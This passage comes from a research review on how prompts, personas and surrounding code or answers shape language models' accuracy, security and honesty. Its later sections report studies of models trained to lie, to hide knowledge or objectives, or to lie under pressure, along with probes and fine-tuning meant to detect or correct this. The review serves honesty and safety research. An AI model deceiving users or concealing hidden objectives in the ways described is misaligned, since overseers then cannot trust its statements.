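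The choice of metric accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. Graders who look for depth and structure tend to find gains, while studies that score against an answer key mostly find no effect or a loss. Where scores against an answer key do rise sharply, the baseline prompt usually either didn't ask the model to reason first or produced answers in a format that the scoring program misread. The type of model accounts for more of the disagreement, since assigning a role hardly changes the results of some models and strongly changes those of others, in both directions.

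### An author's name in a program

All of these models had been trained as assistants. GitHub Copilot in 2021 was closer to a pure predictor. It ran on OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to continue code, and completed whatever file a programmer had open. Many such files contain a line naming the author, so a name there is ordinary metadata rather than an instruction to imitate that person.

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested what such a line does. They wrote part of a web application that removes an email address from a database, collected up to 25 suggestions for the missing function, and counted how many were vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. Then they made one change at a time.

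| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author line naming Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 |
| Author line naming Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 |
| Comment "NOTE: fixed" | 9 of 25 |
| Comment "NOTE: fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the instructions | 10 of 25 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Instructions reworded | 10 of 25 |

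Petrov is the lead author of urllib3, at the time the most popular third-party library for the programming language Python. Pearce and colleagues expected his name to help because they assumed people had checked such popular code for security faults. The count fell from six to four. The lead researcher's own name raised it to 11. The comments about a fix also raised it, although the researchers had assumed that "NOTE: fixed" would accompany repaired code.

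None of these results is strong evidence. If the name had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between six and four would still occur 73% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The figure is 14% for Pearce's name and 54% for "NOTE: fixed". These figures assume that the 25 suggestions are independent, but they are the top suggestions for a single prompt. Replacing spaces with tabs had exactly the same effect as "NOTE: fixed", though tabs give Copilot little reason to infer a careless author.

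The unchanged file's low rate of vulnerable suggestions may be due to chance. The 14 edits that did not add another database function produced 129 vulnerable suggestions out of 346, or 37%. If the unchanged file had the same underlying rate, it would still produce six or fewer in 25 about one time in eight. The two edits that added a function had far larger effects, so nearby code seems to matter more than an author's name.

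The experiment covers one programming task and one type of fault in an early version of one product. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated another part of the study with a newer Copilot and found that the share of vulnerable Python suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. They did not repeat the tests with names and comments.

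### When a changed answer means anything

The tabs illustrate a general problem with these experiments. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases given to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The swap changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

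An experimenter cannot change only the patient's gender, or only the author's ability, in a prompt, because every edit also changes the words, how many there are and how familiar they are to the model. Yang and colleagues therefore call such an edit a compound treatment. As a control, they propose paraphrasing the same prompt without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of the tokens, and testing whether the intended edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. The share of tokens matters because larger edits change more answers. For one medical question, changing 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, and changing 60% altered 14%.

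Yang and colleagues used this control to re-examine an earlier finding that a patient's gender and writing style sway medical advice. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, and all five concerned a more colourful style in the smaller of two models. Repeating each prompt to measure random variation is not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded that variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

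The control doesn't hide large effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. A test for a shift in a particular direction can also detect a small effect. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked the model whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Female versions consistently shifted the model towards "nurse", but by so little that its answer rarely changed.

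For persona prompts, the direction is what matters. If a label changes 14% of the answers and half of the changes are improvements, accuracy stays where it was. If the label makes the model predict an abler author, improvements should outnumber losses. When *f* is the share of questions on which the model switches between right and wrong, and *N* is the number of questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about

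√(*f* / *N*)

With *f* at 14%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for 254 questions and 0.8 for 2,410. A matching role raised MMLU accuracy by 0.4 points, and an effect that small is twice its standard error only with about 35,000 questions. Zheng and colleagues could detect it because they pooled many roles and several models.

One persona study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), did control for wording. It tested seven models with 162 personas and with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In every model and on all five datasets, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases, so a persona's content affects the output beyond the effect of rewording. That fits the worse results from "amateur" and young-child personas, but it doesn't establish that expert personas help.

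Yang and colleagues warn against treating a failure to beat the paraphrase control as proof of no effect, because paraphrases can change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict. Their most sensitive measures require the probabilities of individual tokens, which some companies do not release and which are not very informative for long answers.

### Why an expert's name does so little

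One explanation is that the label "expert" is poor evidence of expertise. People claim expertise they lack far more often than they deny expertise they have. Suppose (with invented numbers) that experts write 30% of the answers to some question. The word "expert" appears with 60% of their answers and 30% of everyone else's, while "amateur" appears with 1% and 20%. Conditioning on "expert" then raises the chance of an expert author from 30% to 46%, but conditioning on "amateur" lowers it to 2%. An ideal predictor would therefore show the pattern in these studies, in which labels of low ability affect performance more than labels of high ability.

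This explanation also fits Copilot, for which an unfamiliar name carries almost no information, and the chess network Maia-2, which responded strongly to rating labels. Those labels had always been true in its training data, whereas anyone can type "You are an expert", whether or not it is true.

The same pattern would appear if the model already answered as well as it could. An expert persona cannot add ability the network lacks, even though a 2-year-old's persona can make its answers worse. Developers reward post-trained models for correct answers whether or not the prompt mentions an expert, so the default author is presumably already good. Similarly, the skill vector in chess helped far less from the normal starting position than after random moves, when the model had more lost skill to recover. Vicuna's slot-machine play improved as the persona's age rose to 20 and then stopped improving,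 which also looks like a ceiling.

But a ceiling alone would leave accuracy unchanged, and on MMLU an expert persona lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3 points. A ceiling also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4, a strong model, gave deeper answers when it had a role. The model evidently had relevant material that it left out by default.

Both results make sense if post-training has taught models to treat the label as a request for a style. Assistants learn to follow instructions about tone, format and level of detail, and "answer as a cardiologist" looks like one of these. Such a request should add depth and specialist terms, reduce clarity and leave accuracy about the same, as Xiao and colleagues found. It should also compete with other instructions in the prompt, as Ji and colleagues found. The results of Hu and colleagues also fit this explanation, since the models most heavily trained on system prompts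 had both the largest losses on MMLU and the largest gains in safety.

Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Every persona, whatever its field, improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and experts in the task's field helped hardly more than the others. If the models had been inferring a more capable author, an expert in the relevant field should have helped more than one in an unrelated field.

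The change in style is weaker evidence than it looks. Real cardiologists also write in more depth and less plainly than other people, so a predictor that correctly inferred that the author was a cardiologist would change its style in the same way. The two accounts imply different accuracy on questions that a cardiologist would get right and the default author would get wrong. Few of these studies isolate such questions, and a model that can't answer them whichever author the prompt describes would score the same under either account.

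For current assistants, the results best fit a ceiling on accuracy combined with a request for style. Poor evidence better explains the results for Copilot, and probably for base models in general. In the psychological experiments of Binz and colleagues, a description of the participant hardly improved base models' predictions either. But more than one explanation can hold at once, and the studies so far cannot show how much each contributes. Zheng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues all tested post-trained models. To separate the three explanations, a study would need to test the same labels on a base model and its post-trained version, with paraphrases of equal length as a control and questions that the model gets right only some of the time. If a label that had always been accurate in training raised accuracy where "expert"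 did not, poor evidence would be the main obstacle. If neither label raised accuracy, the model was probably already answering as accurately as it could.

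## Prompting studies: competence inferred from the text itself

If a predictor infers the author from the context, the quality of the work already there should be stronger evidence of competence than the word "expert". Anyone can type that word, but writing a correct program takes some competence. Code is convenient for testing this because researchers can run what the model writes.

### Bugs in the examples

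OpenAI ran such a test on Codex, the model behind the first GitHub Copilot, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The test used 158 short programming problems, each with a description of a function and a set of checks. For 30 of them, the researchers also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a one-character typo. In one condition, they placed three problems with correct solutions before each new problem. In another, the three solutions were all subtly wrong, and a further condition had no examples.

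Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones. The instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

An ideal predictor would show the same gap. Suppose (with invented numbers) that careless programmers write 30% of files and put a subtle bug in 40% of their functions, while careful programmers put one in 5% of theirs.

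| Examples in the context | Chance that the author is careless | Chance that the next function is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 84.5% |
| Three correct functions | 9.7% | 91.6% |
| Three buggy functions | 99.5% | 60.2% |

A model too weak to distinguish buggy code from correct code would stay in the top row whatever the examples were. The gap should therefore widen as models get better at recognising bugs. But a widening gap is not strong evidence for this account, because the gap would also widen if buggy examples reduced every model's success rate by the same proportion. If that reduction were a fifth, a model that solves 10% of problems would lose two percentage points and one that solves 30% would lose six.

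Two other mechanisms could produce the gap without any inference about the author. The model might copy a particular pattern from the prompt, such as a loop that stops one element early. Odd or inconsistent material might also distract the model and make its output worse, whoever wrote it. OpenAI's researchers thought distraction was unlikely to matter much, because the GitHub training data contains plenty of code with bugs like these.

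Larger drops can be less informative about whether a model infers the author's competence. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish, and success rates fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. One reason is that the models often wrote the same completion as they had without the bug, and it no longer worked. In those cases the model did not react to the bug, so its failure is not evidence that it inferred a worse author.

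A model can also produce a bug that nothing in the context suggests. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that had been fixed in Java projects and gave seven models only the code before each faulty line. On average, 44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o 83% were. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that models wrote the buggy version more often than the fix, especially when only the bug had appeared in their training data. A fair test of the context's effect therefore has to use the same task in different contexts, as the Codex test did.

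### The gap in current coding agents

The gap persists in much stronger models. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that explore a project's files before writing anything. The agents had to replace code removed from the site of a known memory-safety fault in a real C or C++ project, working from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had one version in which similar code elsewhere in the project guarded against the fault and one in which it did not. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and a known attack failed.

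All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. With a reminder to follow good security practice, it still fell from 100% to 68%. Some models may have memorised the original projects, but that can't explain a difference between two versions of the same task.

In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications in a folder that also held finished applications they didn't need. Compared with an empty folder, insecure finished applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

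These agents seem to have copied their neighbours' faults more than they inferred a careless author. Faults of types that could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. A programmer who stores passwords in plain text is probably careless about other things too, so an agent that inferred such an author should have written less secure code in general. But with only 288 runs per model and condition, Sun and colleagues could have missed a general effect of a point or two.

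When asked to review their own vulnerable code, three of the agents identified the fault in 70% of cases on average. When asked separately to explain their choices, they cited other, similar faulty code in 77% of cases. These explanations agree with the results for different types of fault, though they are not reliable evidence of what caused a choice.

A small example in *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) also suggests copying. GPT-4o kept a wrong operator that matched the surrounding lines, giving it a probability of 100%, but corrected one that didn't match, even though both errors are evidence of a careless programmer.

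Untidy code is another possible sign of a weak author. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of projects that behave identically but differ in duplication, dead code and tangled logic. Over 660 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the tidy projects and 92.1% in the messy ones. The agent used 7–8% fewer tokens in the tidy projects and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The similar pass rates count against the idea that the model infers competence from style, although the messy code did work, and scores above 90% leave little room for tidy code to improve them.

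### A model's own mistakes

In a long task, most of the context may be the model's own work. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in that work lead to further mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

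Small errors add up in any long task. A model that gets each step right with a constant probability *p* has a chance of *p*ᵗ of completing *t* steps, so with *p* at 99% it would have an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps

But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Either the length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. The context was equally long in every condition, so only the errors could explain a difference between conditions. Any decline that remains when all the earlier answers are correct comes from length.

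The length of the history and the share of errors in it both affected performance, but only the effect of length shrank in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors increased.

This is what inference about the author would predict. Suppose a predictor starts with every possible error rate equally likely. After *n* answers of which *k* were wrong, it should expect the next one to be wrong with probability

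(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With 25 errors in 99 answers, that is about 26%. A larger model may be better at making this prediction, but it could also be copying a pattern of unrelated totals or getting distracted by an inconsistent record.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. They stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains such models to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Deleting older turns helped, but that only works when the task doesn't depend on them.

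Reasoning helps less reliably when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before writing a new one. The table shows accuracy on 13 moderately hard problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
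|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Accuracy usually still dropped when the models were told that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because its solutions can be written as trees and compared by counting the edits needed to turn one into another. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it than the ones they wrote without it. A weak author would make more mistakes but would have no particular reason to make the same ones, so the similarity suggests that the models were copying the draft.

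In runs where the model correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models partly or fully recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error raised its accuracy on the 2024 competition from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

### The reader and the author

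A prompt contains evidence about the person asking as well as about the author of the answer. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) opens with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests a brown ball, while "colour" would suggest a black and white one.

Ideally, an experimenter would set the user's background inside the model and compare the answers, but nobody knows where to find it there. Jin and colleagues therefore use what they call an indirect intervention:

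1. Take a question written in the style of one background.
2. Rewrite it in the style of another background without changing its meaning.
3. Collect the model's answers to both versions.
4. Repeat this for many questions and test whether the paired answers differ.

Strictly, this sets only the wording, not the inferred background. Wording can change an answer in other ways, as Yang and colleagues showed with paraphrase controls for medical questions.

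Across 1,650 questions in American and British English, all seven models' answers differed significantly between the two dialects. The test was whether the similarity of paired answers fell below a set threshold. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain part of the difference.

The next test used 518 essay topics in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners. Jin and colleagues conclude that only one model, Alpaca, wrote essays whose quality varied with the style of English. But by their own significance threshold, essay quality differed between at least two of the styles for six of the seven models. The differences went in opposite directions for different models, so the models did not generally write worse essays for people with less standard English.

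In the last test, the user stated a belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 answered 88.7% of the questions correctly after a true belief and about seven points fewer after a false one. The prompts with false beliefs were also longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

This drop has two possible explanations. The model may have inferred a reader who welcomes misinformation and tailored its answer to them, or the false statement may have made an unreliable author more likely for the whole text. The distinction matters because a good author writing for a beginner leaves out detail but remains correct, while a weak author makes mistakes. Someone who gets an oversimplified answer can tell the model that they are a specialist, but that may not help if the model is predicting a weak author. Making that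 author less likely would take some good work in the context.

The competence of the person asking and that of the person answering are hard to separate in ordinary text, because beginners often ask questions where other beginners answer them. A clumsy question is therefore evidence about both people. Chat formatting at least marks who wrote what, but the code that Codex continued had no such markers, and the user and the predicted author were normally the same programmer.

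Coding agents may also treat existing code as evidence of what its owners want, just as a competent programmer who joins a project follows its conventions because the owners presumably prefer them. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points, which is consistent with both this explanation and simple copying.

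An experiment could vary the reader and the author separately by pairing questions worded as a beginner or a specialist would ask them with the opening lines of a good or a poor answer. If the model distinguishes the two, the question's wording should mainly affect how technical the rest of the answer is, and the opening lines should affect how accurate it is. Longer-term effects on users are even less clear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, instructed its models not to speculate about users and calls the effects of such inferences an important gap.

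### Separating a weak author from copying and distraction

To tell the three mechanisms apart, researchers could extend the Codex test with more kinds of examples, all of the same length and followed by the same tasks. For each mechanism, the table shows how the new code should compare with code written after ordinary correct examples.

| Examples in the context | Weak author | Copying | Distraction |
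|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs of a type that the new task allows | More bugs of all types | More bugs of that type | More bugs of all types |
| Bugs of a type that the new task rules out | More bugs | No change | More bugs |
| Bugs that the author points out as someone else's | Little change | More bugs of that type | More bugs |
| Correct code in a very unusual style | Little change | Little change | More bugs |

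The mechanisms can operate together, so the sizes of the effects matter as well as their direction. If irrelevant bugs in the prompt lowered the quality of the model's output much more than unusual but correct code did, the difference would be a rough measure of how strongly the model had inferred an unskilled author.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, neighbours with inapplicable faults did little harm. They resemble the irrelevant bugs in the table. The drafts that Cheng and colleagues marked as wrong, which resemble the bugs attributed to someone else, did a good deal of harm. Both results favour copying over inference about a weak author, but they come from post-trained models. Such inference is more plausible in base models, for which the Codex test is still the most relevant evidence.

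A further test would be to leave the irrelevant bugs in place and raise the model's internal estimate of the author's skill, as Karvonen did for chess games with random openings. If that restored the quality of the code, the bugs had probably lowered it by leading the model to infer a less skilled author.

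## Honest authors: sincerity, knowledge and truth

A capable author can still mislead people, so trustworthy research requires an author who is also honest. Honesty is harder to measure than skill because an answer is honest only if it matches what its author believes. The author of generated text is a character that the model predicts, and the model's own information may contradict what that character believes.

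### Four properties of one answer

Suppose a prompt introduces Dr Marsh, "a physician who never overstates the evidence", and asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model continues, "I should be candid that the research has limits, but yes, over the years it does." Later in the document, we learn that Marsh sells joint supplements and privately thinks knuckle-cracking strengthens the joints. In an ordinary chat, the same model correctly answers that knuckle-cracking has no particular effect.

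| Property | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding honest | Does the text read like the work of a candid person? | Yes |
| Sincerity | Does the author believe what the text states? | No, Marsh believes the opposite |
| Knowledge | Are the author's beliefs true? | No, the joints get no stronger |
| The model's own honesty | Does the text match what the model represents as true? | No, judging by the chat |

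The prompt affected only the tone. Calling an author honest or expert is weak evidence that they are. Stronger evidence could make a sincere and well-informed author probable, but the model's honesty might still fail because the model may lack the knowledge such an author would have.

### An informed author and an ignorant predictor

Leo Gao describes this problem in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate human demonstrators, and predicting text is a large-scale case of it. Like the shop staff who had looked up delivery dates, an expert relies on knowledge that the model may lack when stating a date or a citation. The best prediction then averages over the possible dates, just as it averages over possible authors. Sampling from this average amounts to drawing a date from the model's own guesses and then writing what someone who knew it would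 write, so the text sounds as confident as an expert's but is only as accurate as a guess.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a user asks for the year of an obscure treaty. Experts give a year 96% of the time and other people 30% of the time, and otherwise they say they don't know. The model has narrowed the date to 20 equally likely years, so any year it gives has a 5% chance of being right. As in the earlier example, the label "expert" raises the chance that the author is an expert from 10% to 40%.

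| Author | Wrong year | Right year | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 34.8% | 1.8% | 63.4% |
| Labelled "expert" | 53.6% | 2.8% | 43.6% |
| Certainly an expert | 91.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The more strongly a prompt suggests an expert author, the more often the model answers with an invented year. Even do(author = expert) would only produce the bottom row, because changing the author doesn't give the model any new information. At temperature zero, the label would change the answer from always "I don't know" to always an invented year.

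Gao stresses that the model gives no sign of this. Users can supply missing facts in the context, but they would have to think of everything the expert might know, and the model silently fills in whatever they forget. The model may also lack a skill. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will use a calculator too rarely. If the model instead knows more than the author, it looks up things it doesn't need and then decides as badly as the author would.

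This is compatible with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, because they measured confidence by asking the same question many times. The model in the example would pass their test because it would give each of the 20 years about 5% of the time, even though each single answer would sound certain. Repeating the question is therefore a useful check on a base model, but it stops working if post-training makes the model settle on one of the 20 years.

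Gao expects training by reward to help, because an overconfident agent earns less, but that depends on the reward. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing the year scores 0.05 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Admitting ignorance scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1/19 of a point. Gao also warns that models can exploit flaws in a reward, and that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model discourages corrections of overconfidence as much as any other change.

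One could measure how much an expert label increases such inventions by asking the model about nonexistent treaties and papers, with and without the label, and counting the invented details.

### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

An author who admits ignorance should reduce such inventions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested such an author on GPT-3, then a base model. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a myth or misconception, including one about cracking your knuckles. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualified, and they scored informativeness separately.

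The default prompt contained a few trivia questions with sensible answers. The "helpful" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contained three questions with the answers a conspiracy theorist would give. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

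| Prompt | True | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (default) | 20.4% | 18.2% | 19% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% | 25% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% | 31% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% | 34% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% | 11% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 94% |

The Professor Smith prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but most of the added answers were uninformative. True and informative answers rose by only 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and were slightly rarer than with no prompt. Still, GPT-3 mostly declined questions it would otherwise have answered falsely. If it had declined at random, true and informative answers would have fallen proportionally, to about 12%. The prompt therefore made GPT-3's answers more honest, though it added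 little knowledge.

The professor may not have contributed much. The chat prompt mentions neither expertise nor honesty, only two users with names like Sam4621, yet its informative answers were true almost as often as with the professor prompt. The default prompt was also at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with it. But this filtering explains only a small part of the difference, since on the 380 questions they hadn't filtered this way, the average truth score was 0.28 with the default prompt and 0.60 with Professor Smith.

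In tests by Lin and colleagues, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller one answered that the mirror would shatter. When a few words were changed to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, and people write that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Part of the trend, though, arose because the small models' answers often contained too little information to be false. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% in the smallest version to 18.2% in the largest.

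### Truthful authors inferred from their answers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers a hypothesis that helps explain why correct trivia answers did not make GPT-3 more truthful. It proposes that models group authors with shared features into personas, and use these personas to tell true statements from false ones and to predict what those authors would write on new topics. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and a synthetic setting.

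If the hypothesis is right, true answers should help only when truthful authors give them more often than other authors do. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a quarter of authors check for myths, and that they answer questions like those in *TruthfulQA* correctly 90% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. Suppose also that on trivia they are right 98% of the time and everyone else is right 95% of the time.

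| Correct answers in the context | Chance of an author who checks | Chance that the next myth question is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 37.5% |
| Five on trivia | 28% | 40% |
| Two on myths | 87% | 81% |

Almost anyone can name the president in 1955, so a correct answer is little evidence that the author sees through superstitions. The conspiracy theorist's answers are far more distinctive, and they did lower GPT-3's score. Lin and colleagues left questions from their own test out of the prompts because they suspected such examples would make a model look more truthful than it would be in real use.

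The inference also requires that authors who are truthful about one topic tend to be truthful about others. If doctors were reliable about medicine but as superstitious as anyone else about mirrors, true medical answers would not make true answers about mirrors more likely. The features that truthful authors share may also include an encyclopedic style, which a careful liar can copy.

### Truths that a model represents but does not state

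A false answer alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 represented the truth and wrote something else. To study such cases, researchers train models to state falsehoods about things they demonstrably represent. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors if and only if "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal states for prompts without "Bob". According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which reproduced the experiments, such probes could recover the correct answer even when "Bob" was present and the model's output was wrong.

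The name "Bob" had become a perfectly reliable label for an author who gets things wrong, much like a low rating given to the chess network Maia-2. Both labels changed the output but left much of the relevant information inside the models. The probes' training data included none of Bob's prompts, so they could not simply have learned to reverse his errors.

Prompts can sometimes extract such information too. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, a model would write replies suited to a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods were based on prefilling, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model finishes it. Prefilling changes the evidence about the author, because the reply now begins with words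 a secretive author would be unlikely to write.

Probes for deception have proved fragile on new data. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest in which all five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one dataset unlike their training data, tending to score lies as more honest than honest statements. A probe that works for Bob may rely on a direction that tracks truth in one kind of question and something else in another.

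### Honesty without accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy without looking inside the model. They first ask a question neutrally and take the answer as the model's belief. They then ask again in a situation that pressures the model to lie. The model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and dishonest if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. A model that says the earth is flat when asked neutrally and repeats this under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate.

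Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest. Most leading models did well on earlier truthfulness benchmarks, yet Ren and colleagues found that they had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts the test's scenarios into six types, which include denying well-known facts, defending an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics and continuing a draft that contains falsehoods.

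The pressure often takes the form of a role. In one scenario, the model must speak for the Duggar family, American television celebrities. A pure predictor might correctly infer that their representative would lie, and so write the lie. MASK would count this as dishonesty, which it is for a user who wants the truth. But the result measures how easily describing an author makes the model contradict its own belief, not whether describing an honest author would make it state that belief.

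MASK's test of contradiction also misses the invented treaty date. A model that spreads its probability over 20 years has no belief that the chosen year could contradict, so stating that year is overconfident but not a lie in this sense. A test of honesty about uncertainty would have to compare how confident the text sounds with the probability the model assigns to the claim.

### Making dishonest models honest

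In November 2025, Anthropic compared methods for making models more honest, using 32 models that exhibited different kinds of dishonesty. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that the models were honest 27% of the time on average without any intervention. This rose to 52% when they were fine-tuned, on data unrelated to the tests, to answer honestly even when a prompt encourages deception. Adding certain honesty prompts raised it to 65%.

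Honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. So did training a separate honest persona, which comes close to deliberately giving the model an honest author. For detecting lies, asking the model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82, meaning that a random lie was rated more suspicious than a random true statement 82% of the time. Asking a model fine-tuned for honesty raised the figure to 0.88, while probes did worse.

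A later result is more favourable to steering. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* takes a single honesty direction from a well-behaved model and adds it to the internal state of the model being steered, largely without harming that model's abilities.

| Test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% |
| Honesty of models made broadly misaligned by narrow training | 46.2% | 79.4% |
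| Hidden behaviours discovered in AuditBench | 40% | 85% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the models and tests differ, but they do make it unsafe to conclude that steering cannot work. The direction also kept working after the model it came from was fine-tuned further, though finding it required an honest version of that model.

Fine-tuning has support from more than one group. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that 770 examples were enough for GPT-4.1 to start admitting hidden objectives in quite different tasks. The fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, whereas prefilling revealed none. It became more honest about its behaviour but still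 pursued the objective. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar method of training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts.

Training a model to detect lies has gone less well. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on detectors built with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The detectors failed to generalise and hardly beat those that used only a prompt.

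All these figures assume that the test models represent the truth they fail to state. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of deliberately dishonest models and found little evidence that the models in most of these families believed the opposite of what they stated. Training a model to deny a fact may have changed its belief. If so, some of the remaining failures in such tests are mistakes, which no honesty method could correct. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. However, proving a hidden belief is itself a way of detecting the lie, so the test can include only lies that somebody can detect. Marks is more optimistic, arguing in a comment on *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector* that for many factual statements we can measure whether a model believes them.

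Factual statements are the easy case, since researchers can look up the answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for getting true answers on tasks that people cannot supervise. These methods either use no labels or train on easier tasks in the hope that the honesty carries over. They built datasets around three difficulties such work would realistically face. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three.

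## Setting the author by training or by editing activations

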